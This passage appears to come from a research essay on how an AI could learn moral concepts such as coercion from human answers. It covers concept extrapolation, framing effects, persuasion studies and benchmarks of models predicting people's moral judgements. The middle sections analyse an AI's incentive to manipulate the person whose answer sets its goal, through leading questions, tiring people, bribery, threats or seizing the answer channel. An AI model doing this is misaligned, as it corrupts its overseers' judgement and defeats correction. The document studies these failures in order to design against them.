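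An AI that predicts people would need to represent what they care about, since this affects what they do. It would therefore probably have some concept of coercion, even if it had no other use for one, so researchers have reason to hope they can find the concept inside the AI. But they may instead find the human simulator's concept, "what people would call coercive".

Researchers have begun to look for moral concepts inside language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the categories of moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness and loyalty. One tool for such work is the sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features and has extracted millions of them from a model with eight billion parameters. Suppose one feature is active whenever a text describes unfair treatment. To find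 out whether it represents unfairness or what readers would call unfair, researchers would need cases where readers are known to be mistaken.

### Extending a concept when its features come apart

In his more recent work, Armstrong expects an AI's concepts to stop fitting as it learns more. Filan (2022) interviewed him about this work in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Armstrong uses "model splintering" to mean that the features behind a goal break down or separate, and "concept extrapolation" to mean that a learner extends the goal to the new situation.

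In Armstrong's simplest example, an AI learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The training labels fit both the expressions and the words, so the AI doesn't need to distinguish them. Then it gains the ability to change the writing and can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy". Its examples don't determine whether that deserves a reward. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the expression and the word no longer match, and to list the ways its goal could extend to such cases, so that someone can say which was meant.

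The list can get long. If k yes-or-no features always agree in the examples, there are 2^k possible combinations of them, and the examples give labels for only two. The number of concepts that fit is therefore

2^(2^k − 2)

With two features, as in the pictures, there are four concepts. The AI could go by the face, go by the word, require both, or accept either. With three features there are 64, and with five over a billion.

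Armstrong proposes using unlabelled data to narrow the list. He describes a task in which each picture shows one digit above another. Two zeros get the label "zero" and two ones get the label "one". A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that predicts the label. If the AI then sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits can differ, and it can ignore distinctions between curves that still occur together. This improves on looking for inductive ambiguities in the labelled examples alone, because the AI asks only about features that it has reason to think occur separately.

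The same approach could work for coercion. In every labelled plan, the worker has one body and one continuous set of memories. Once the AI learns that companies can copy uploaded workers, it knows that these two features don't always occur together, and it can ask the person whether a company that keeps only the copy that agrees is coercing the worker.

Armstrong also strongly believes, though he hasn't proved it, that the right extension will often be easy to find. For an AI trained on videos of happy people, the concept that best fits the examples is "videos of happy people", which would lead it to fill the universe with videos. But an AI with a good model of the world could easily think of actual happy people as well, since they explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. If someone ruled out the first concept, the second would be a strong candidate. This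 is plausible for happiness in familiar surroundings, but it doesn't help much with the copied worker, where several extensions seem about equally natural.

In physics, there is often only one reasonable way to extend a concept. Energy after relativity isn't quite the same concept as energy before it, but it is clearly the successor. Armstrong's counterexample is temperature, which has two successors: the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. A legal example is closer to coercion. When aeroplanes arrived, courts had to decide whether owning a field meant owning all the air above it. Old disputes about fences didn't settle this, and the courts eventually decided that the owner had rights only to the lower air.

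Scientists can also test an extended concept by its predictions and drop it if it does badly, but no observation would show that an AI had extended "person" to the wrong uploaded minds. Armstrong doesn't claim that any theory guarantees success. His mathematical framework allows simple cases in which extrapolation works and others in which there are too many options and mistakes do too much harm, so he regards the question as mostly experimental. He and his colleagues have published a benchmark that tests whether an AI produces several candidate goals when features that had occurred together separate. The experiments he described to Filan were in image classification, a very different task from judging contracts with uploaded workers.

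His favourite success is the extension of "all men are created equal", from the 1776 American Declaration of Independence, to votes for women, which the United States guaranteed in 1920. He sees a fairly direct path from one to the other. Most of the signers would probably have said no if asked whether the sentence meant that women should vote. An AI that had asked them and taken their answer as final would have rejected an extension that most people now think is right.

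## Whether a person's answers can serve as the standard

If a person's answer determines what an AI should do, the AI may gain by influencing the answer. A complete model of her makes this easier because it shows which influences would work. Her answers also depend on how the question is worded and what she was just thinking about, so even an AI with no reason to steer her needs some way to tell which answers to use as the standard.

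### When it pays to change the answer

The incentive to change a person's answer already appears in Arbital's simple rule, under which an AI pursues one of two goals depending on the person's signal. Suppose an AI plans a company's sales, and a person is about to tell it which definition of coercion to use. The AI's best permitted plan scores 10 under the threat definition and 4 under the refusal definition, which rules out more plans. The person would choose the refusal definition if left alone, and changing her answer would lower the AI's score by 1. The AI therefore scores 4 if it doesn't interfere and 10 − 1 = 9 if it changes her answer.

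Changing the answer is worthwhile here whenever doing so reduces the value of the outcome by less than 6. Uncertainty about what she will say doesn't remove the incentive. If she would choose the threat definition anyway with probability p, leaving her alone is worth 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p, on average. Interfering with a deduction of 1 is worth 9, so it is better unless p is at least five sixths.

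An AI may be able to influence people's answers with simple methods. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, using ambiguous words and asking leading questions. At the extreme, the AI could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and send itself the answers.

Armstrong works out what properties a learner needs in order to have no such motive. His example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that thinks it equally likely that cake is good and that death is good. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which is good. Each cake is worth 1 if cake is good and 0 otherwise, and each death is valued the same way.

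A badly designed agent uses its present, divided values to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will kill three people, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. It values killing three people without asking at 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

Armstrong's first condition requires the agent to judge each possible future by the values it would have in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

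This isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the person will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay divided and it can still count three deaths as worth 1.5, so it prefers not to hear what it already knows she would say. A good model of the person makes this failure more likely. Armstrong's second condition rules it out. For every utility function u, every fact h and every action a,

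E[ P(u is correct | h, a) ] = P(u is correct | h)

The agent can't expect any of its actions to make any set of values seem more or less likely to be correct. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

The equation has to hold given each fact h, as well as overall. Suppose the agent will be able to make three units of either cake or death but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which. If it asks which is good, it will be told that it's whichever one it can make less of. Overall, cake and death remain equally likely to be good, but the agent would still rather not ask, because asking would get it 1 unit of value and not asking would get it an expected 1.5. Armstrong's condition removes this motive too.

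Asking a leading question is also an action, so the condition applies to it. If a person's answers are the standard, whatever she says is correct by definition, and an AI can change what is correct by rewording its question. To meet the condition, the AI has to treat her answer as evidence about something the wording doesn't affect, and allow for the wording's effect when interpreting it.

Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that meets the condition, or whether the condition is too strict to be useful. He also describes a cruder design that pays the agent compensation when its values change. If it switches from utility function u to v, its new score is

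v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it doesn't switch)

In the sales example, an AI that moves from the threat definition to the refusal definition expects a score of 4 instead of 10. Its new score is therefore 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 on average, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing the change. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the channel through which people correct it, and may dismantle that channel for spare parts. It will also sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now. Indifference also doesn't help the agent arrive at good values, which Armstrong calls the much bigger part of the problem.

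### Predicting what she would say if left alone

With a complete model, the AI can use a more direct remedy. It can predict what the person would say if nobody interfered with her, use that prediction as the standard, and leave the real person alone. In the complete table's notation, the standard is π(h₀, q), her reply to question q, where h₀ is her life up to now. Nothing the AI does later can change that entry, so it gains nothing by drugging or bribing her. Hibbard's revised formula uses the same idea, with the person as she is now rating possible futures. If an AI has already spent a year talking to her, its designers might want h₀ to end before those conversations began.

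The remedy fails if the AI can choose q. Suppose each accurate description of a certain coercive plan has an independent 1% chance of getting her to agree to it. An AI that tries 100 descriptions on its model of her has about a 63% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.99^100). With 1,000 descriptions, success is almost certain. Real descriptions resemble each other, so the chances wouldn't be independent, but an AI could search through far more than a thousand and so manipulate its model of her without ever speaking to her.

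Designers could prevent this search by fixing the wording before the AI finds out how she would respond. Arguments are harder to deal with, because anyone who wants the person's considered verdict will want her to hear good arguments, and an AI may be better than anyone else at finding them. Soares discusses an AI that looks for moral arguments that would bring its operators to a stable view, instead of simulating all of their reflection. If it looks for the most persuasive arguments that people approve of afterwards, it may find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions.

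The obvious correction, allowing only valid arguments, requires someone to judge which arguments are valid. In everyday life, an argument that persuades intelligent and sceptical people is often valid. But a very powerful search for persuasive arguments could find one that is invalid yet almost irresistible. To get a label for this argument, the AI must show it to a person, but she will call it valid because it has persuaded her, which makes her label worthless. Soares sees the same problem in asking a superintelligence for a paper on consciousness that would leave readers feeling they fully understood the subject.

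Predicting her label instead of asking for it doesn't help, because the simulated person has to read the argument too. She could say in advance which methods of persuasion she rejects, such as flattery or repetition late at night. This would catch some bad arguments, but Soares thinks that people hardly know beforehand what will persuade them, and that nobody could list every form of argument as valid or invalid. Limiting the AI's search to arguments that a thoughtful friend might have found seems more promising, because persuasiveness and validity should then go together about as well as they usually do. However, she would never hear the arguments that only an AI could have found.

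### How well present systems persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems can move people's opinions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

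Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours on average. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

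The debaters who returned for a second experiment could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words at human speed. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly failed to notice inaccuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

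The effects also extended to how much money people gave. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results count against using a person's verdict straight after a conversation with an AI as a label, since people couldn't tell when false claims had moved them. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and an AI asking an honest question might have much less effect. The main experiments also concerned policies, and people who learn relevant facts about a policy may have good reason to change their minds. The study gives no example of Soares's irresistible argument either. In the opinion experiments, the AI shifted answers by 12.9 points on a scale of 100, which falls far short of being able to get people to give any chosen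 answer. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

This fading would not constrain an AI that needs a person's approval only once. Designers could use the fading as a partial test by counting only verdicts that the person still gives months after the conversation. A complete model of the person could predict those verdicts without the wait.

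### Answers that depend on how someone asks

People's answers vary even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. Among those told that the first response would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the first. Another group was told that 400 people would die under the first response, which is the same outcome, and 22% chose it.

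A person's answers can also depend on the order of the questions. Many people approve of diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several, but reject pushing someone in front of the train to stop it. Their verdict on either case can depend on which they hear about first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people, so training in ethics doesn't seem to remove the effect.

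Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that asking about a preference is itself an intervention in how it forms. They reject the view that these effects are errors in measuring a preference that was there all along. They draw on a long line of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. What people seem to prefer can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or name a price. Choosing can also change what people want, since they often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. This happens mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain, which is exactly when an AI would ask a clarifying question.

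A complete model predicts all of this correctly, and so it returns many answers. For the savings scheme, it might predict these:

| What she considered just before | Question | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Does the scheme coerce workers? | No |
| Robbery at gunpoint | Does the scheme coerce workers? | No |
| Manipulation by text alone | Does the scheme coerce workers? | Yes |
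| Nothing relevant | Does the scheme coerce workers who never notice it? | Yes |
| Nothing relevant | Does the scheme coerce workers who can leave with one click? | No |

All of these questions can be honest, because it is true both that some workers never notice the scheme and that all of them can leave with one click. Just ten yes-or-no choices about how to ask produce 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the question. The AI could go with the majority answer, but that would depend on which ten choices the designers had thought of. If they added more versions that mention the workers who never notice, the majority might change.

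Still, it is useful to know how much her answers vary between versions of a question. She would presumably call the robbery coercive under every version, while her verdict on the savings scheme changes easily. An AI with a complete model of her could check this for any plan and act only where her answers are stable. Asking the real person a thousand versions of one question would be impractical, and the early versions would affect her answers to the later ones. An unstable answer is a good sign that she has no settled verdict for the AI to find, but a stable answer can still be wrong, since a prejudiced one may stay the same however the question is worded.

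### Choosing a course of reflection

Many philosophers would let reflection decide between the conflicting answers. In one such process, a person compares her verdicts on particular cases with her general principles, and revises whichever she finds less convincing until they fit together. John Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. If she notices that the number of lives lost is the same under both descriptions of the disease, she will probably want to give the same answer to both.

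Reflection of this kind removes inconsistencies, but there may be several ways to remove them. Suppose she believes that coercion requires a threat, that manipulation by text is coercive, and that the savings scheme isn't. These beliefs conflict, because the manipulation involves no threat. She could keep the principle and give up her verdict on manipulation, or she could adopt the refusal definition, which may lead her to change her mind about the savings scheme. Both resulting sets of beliefs are consistent, and which one she reaches may depend on the case she considers first.

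An AI could carry out the reflection on her behalf. Soares describes a system that takes a model of its operator and predicts what she would decide if she knew everything the system knows, or had considered many moral arguments. He cites Christiano's informal 2014 proposal for specifying a person's "enlightened judgment" as a way a system could perhaps do this safely. With a complete table, the system only has to look up the prediction, so the difficulty lies in saying which course of reflection makes judgement enlightened. Soares also points out that a very detailed simulation of someone thinking might itself be conscious, which would raise an ethical problem.

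Rosati doubts that one person could be as fully informed as Ideal Advisor accounts require. To know what it would be like to live as a soldier or as a nun, a woman might have to live that life, with the outlook it would give her. She may not be able to hold both outlooks at once, and if she takes them up one after the other, the second may change how she remembers the first. Even someone who could hold both at once might be so unlike the original woman that it would be unclear why her advice should count.

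Wei Dai's worry that different experiences lead to different values applies here too, because a course of reflection is itself an experience. Suppose she would call the savings scheme coercive after a year of talking to workers who never noticed it, but not after a year of talking to pensioners who are grateful for it. The restriction to her actual past doesn't settle which year should count, because both lie in her future. If the AI lets all her possible future selves vote, someone must decide which selves get a vote and how much each vote counts. Soares notes that acting under uncertainty about the right utility function closely resembles the problem of combining votes.

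*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better information settles only some of these conflicts. If a person changes her mind because she learns a fact, the AI can reasonably follow the later preference. But people also change through drift, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by getting used to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Their later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. An AI that serves only a person's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways, and one that averages over her whole life has to decide how much weight to give each period. Telling legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones would help, but the paper says it isn't obvious how to do so.

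### When asking invites a decision

Even perfect reflection might not produce a single answer about what a good life for someone would be. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses choices in which each option is better in some ways and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. She denies that ignorance is always what makes them hard.

Chang's simplest case is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Someone tastes both and judges that neither tastes better to her. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But when she adds whipped cream to the pie, she may find that it tastes better than the plain pie and still not better than the sorbet. In that case, the sorbet and the plain pie weren't equally good. More information wouldn't help, because she has tasted both and is the authority on how they taste to her.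 Chang says that such options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

Chang thinks that choices between careers can be like this. A woman might find that philosophy offers her intellectual excitement and law offers her financial security, and that a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the matter. On Chang's view, she can then commit herself to one of them, and the commitment gives her a new reason. If she commits to the excitement of philosophy, philosophy may really be the better career for her.

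If this is right, there is no best answer for her to report when an AI asks which career would be better, because she hasn't yet committed herself to one. A complete model could predict that she will choose philosophy, but the prediction can't supply her new reason, which comes from her act of commitment. An AI that enrolled her in a philosophy course because of that prediction would be acting on a reason that doesn't exist yet. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which reports a talk by Chang, people can also drift into an option without committing themselves to it, as many drift into relationships. An AI that only observed the choice might not be able to tell whether she had committed or drifted.

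Some philosophers instead explain hard choices by vagueness, holding that it is indeterminate which career is better. Chang replies in *Human in the Loop!* that people may settle a vague case arbitrarily, but that it is wrong to flip a coin between options that are on a par without some outside reason, such as saving time. This isn't decisive, because someone who thought the case was vague could still dislike leaving her career to chance. On either view, an AI shouldn't claim to have found the better career. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that present designs have trouble even with this, because agents that optimise several objectives at once can't recognise when options are incommensurable. He adds that handing such cases to a human isn't enough in many settings.

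Chang's view works better for the concept of a good life than for coercion. A woman's commitment to a career can change what is best for her because she has special authority over her own career, but she has no such authority over other people's freedom. If the savings scheme traps workers who never notice it, her commitment to the view that it is acceptable doesn't make it acceptable.

### Standards for a role

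Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should aim to meet the standards that suit its social role, such as those for a good assistant, rather than aim to satisfy a person's preferences. The assistant would still need to learn what each user wants, but the standards would determine how it uses that knowledge.

They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When a company pays people to compare two answers from a language model, it usually asks which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters are judging how well the answers meet a standard rather than saying what they want for themselves, as a teacher might when marking an essay whose conclusion she dislikes.

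A good assistant, on their account, doesn't assume that it knows a person's values or that her preferences in one context carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change through exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate them. It may also refuse to help her harm someone else. In the case of the savings scheme, such an assistant might be unable to say whether the default is coercive, but it could tell the company that many workers won't notice they have joined, and suggest a clear letter and an easy way out. Most people on either side of the dispute about coercion could accept that as good assistance.

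Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a relevant stake negotiate and agree on the standards. This still requires normative concepts, since an assistant told not to manipulate people needs to know what manipulation is. It also still requires people's answers, and those people will be as open to framing and persuasion as anyone else. However, they could discuss the standards in public over a long period, with opponents present to object to slanted questions. They could also settle the standards before any particular plan depends on the answer, so an AI would have less to gain from choosing how the questions are worded.

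## How well present systems predict a person's moral judgements

Nobody has a complete predictive model of anyone. Researchers have language models that imitate particular people, or that predict how people in general will judge an action, and they can compare these predictions with real answers. A score of 80% could be excellent or worthless, depending on how often people give the same answer when asked again and how well someone could score by always guessing the most popular answer.

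### How often people agree with themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers repeatedly showed them the same six pairs of patients, with the layout changed. People made their own more usual choice about 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three pairs that divided people.

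Few of the changes seem to have been slips, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They were less stable on the comparisons they found difficult. Runaway-train dilemmas give similar results. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides between sessions. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes another, in which people's average answers to five such dilemmas correlated at 0.66 with their answers at least eight days later. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

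How often people agree with their own earlier answers is a useful benchmark for a predictor, but a predictor can exceed it. Suppose someone favours patient A 86% of the time when asked about the same case. Two of her answers would agree only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time, but a predictor that always named patient A would be right 86% of the time. A complete model of her could do better, because it would include whatever made her choose differently on the other occasions.

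### Simulating people from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They also filled in surveys. A language model then used each person's material to simulate their answers to further questions. The first version of the study reported that the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) called this result encouraging but hard to evaluate, since the data weren't public.

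Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Each score below is the share of 150 questions on which a prediction matched the person's answer.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
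| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same material, with a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and surveys together close two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and asking the person again, so they provide real information about individuals. This is a fairer summary than the 92% obtained by dividing 72.8 by 79.5, because guessing the most common answer gets 75% on that measure. A simulation given only demographic facts agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the person it was supposed to imitate (61%). With the interview and surveys, it agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the simulation of no particular person (64%).

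The same material didn't help predict behaviour in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.29, about the same as for guessing the average choice (0.28). People's own later choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulations' choices were too close to those that would earn the player the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, an AI that learned about fairness from interviews would learn what a person says about fairness better than how she acts on it.

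### Predicting an average and predicting one person

Suppose people rate how coercive a plan is from 0 to 100, and the average rating for the savings default is 40. Anna rates it 50. A predictor that gives everyone the average misses her rating by only 10 points, although it uses no information about her. If it does the same for the robbery and the sale of bread, its predictions will also rise and fall with her ratings, because almost everyone rates the robbery high and the bread low. Its average error and its correlation with her ratings across plans will both look good. To test whether a predictor captures anything specific to Anna, researchers have to check, one plan at a time, whether it predicts who rates that plan higher than other people do.

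Peng and colleagues used both kinds of measure on "digital twins", language models that answer as particular people. They built each twin from more than 500 of the person's survey answers, on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics including fairness, privacy and politics. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a prediction of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833 if the person answered 5.

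| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers as well as 14 demographic facts barely improved their accuracy. It did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. An earlier test of the same twins reported 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again, but it did not compare the twins with simulations given only demographic facts.

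Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, added a missing comparison by predicting each person's answer as the average of everyone else's answers to the same question. This average beat the language model in all four public datasets they used, including this one, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

The researchers then looked at how far people's answers depart from the average. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences between people from noise. About 61% of the variation was lasting, and the model explained about 5%. Most of the lasting variation was specific to the question rather than a general tendency to answer high or low. For example, a woman who is lenient about most things might strongly object to schemes that enrol people by default. The model recovered about a tenth of these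 question-specific differences, while the person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, and two models recovered less of what was specific to the person after further training on people's answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that, on personality questionnaires, many models with a low average error give answers close to the population average, though GPT-4 is a partial exception.

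These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' simulations, which did clearly better than guessing the most common answer. The questions probably explain part of the difference. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people discuss in a long interview, and the simulations could also draw on each person's answers to related survey questions. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar studies. Ahn and colleagues also found that the model predicted people's support for policies far better than their answers to other questions. The two groups used different language models too, so nobody yet knows how much each difference matters. But an AI that needs Anna's verdict on an unusual plan is closer to the situation that Peng and colleagues tested, and it would learn much more by asking her.

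### Moral judgement learned from examples

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, predicts how people in general would judge an action, not how a particular person would. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi's training data, 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled.

Visitors to Delphi's website quickly found absurd verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. People also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and a disclaimer appeared within days. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raised the more basic objection that it is unclear what would make a sample of moral situations representative. It also criticised Delphi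 for mixing moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi outputs that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee.

In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) defend a broad collection of norms by citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That may justify including the coffee example, but advice about allergies is neither a moral norm nor a social convention. The paper reports that Delphi gave the same verdict as the crowdworkers on 92.8% of cases it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, because GPT-4 hadn't learned from the same collection of cases. An older model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% after seeing a few examples. All these baselines are machines,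 so they don't show whether Delphi agrees with the crowdworkers about as often as the crowdworkers agree with one another.

Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on only a thousandth of its training examples, or about 1,700 judgements. This is good evidence that a system that already has broad knowledge of language and everyday life needs few examples to learn ordinary moral judgements. But the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the score doesn't show how well Delphi would do on other kinds of cases.

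Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements, on 259 situations they wrote in which added details change the verdict. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Its verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the right amount 74.5% of the time. A system that had only memorised which words go with "wrong" would probably have done worse.

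Delphi did less well on culture. Its training labels came mainly from educated white Americans, and it classes eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. The researchers also tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. It rejected 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor, homeless or otherwise of low status. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the answers that seemed prejudiced may therefore have described how the world treats these groups.

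### Changing the words and keeping most of the sentence

General language models had meanwhile closely matched people's judgements of moral scenarios from psychology. In one study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 actions correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model was relying on familiar wording. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning substantially. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The table compares people's average ratings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

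| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

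Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording.

One of the four was Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present in *Centaur* as able to predict human behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in words. They built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on roughly ten million responses from 160 psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts the choices of some participants in experiments like these, but questions whether this makes it a theory of how people think. On the reworded scenarios, Centaur's correlation with people's responses was 0.61, no better than the 0.64 of Llama without the extra training, so that training hadn't taught it which changes of wording matter morally.

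The near-perfect scores on the original wording also show little more than that the models can tell plainly good actions from plainly bad ones. Sixteen of the actions were plainly good and 14 plainly bad. The published averages imply that a rule scoring every good action +1 and every bad action −1 would correlate at 0.99 with people's ratings.

The experiment is limited by its models, which are old or small by current standards. A frontier model of 2026 might well distinguish shaming from shaving. Some of the new scenarios are also bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed more about the reworded actions than about the originals.

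Wording that shouldn't matter can also change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on people's own accounts of everyday dilemmas. Retelling a story in the third person reversed 27.3% of the verdicts. Replacing the narrator's regret with a claim to have been justified reversed 11.0%, although that change arguably gives a reader some reason to judge differently. Framing affects people too, so these rates need to be compared with how many human verdicts would change after the same edits.

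### Cases on which people disagree

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on 14 choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model answered the whole series 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly chose the same patient as the majority of people. They differed from people, and from each other, in how much weight they gave to dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants.

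People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. A predictor that always named the majority's choice would therefore match a randomly chosen person's answer 82.7% of the time, not far below the 86% to 88% stability that Boerstler and colleagues found on contested pairs. But it would be wrong every time the person disagreed with the majority, and those are the only cases in which knowing the person's views would improve the prediction.

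Dickerson and colleagues treat the models' consistency as a failure to represent moral disagreement. This criticism is fair if a model stands in for a population. But one person asked 60 times would give much the same answer each time, so consistency isn't a fault in a model of an individual, provided the model gives the answer she would give.

Consistency is more worrying if an AI uses it to decide when to ask questions. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, even when offered the option. A system this decisive might seldom consult the person, even if it followed the cautious procedure for learning the concept of coercion. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often and brought their choices closer to people's, but it didn't fully reproduce people's uncertainty.

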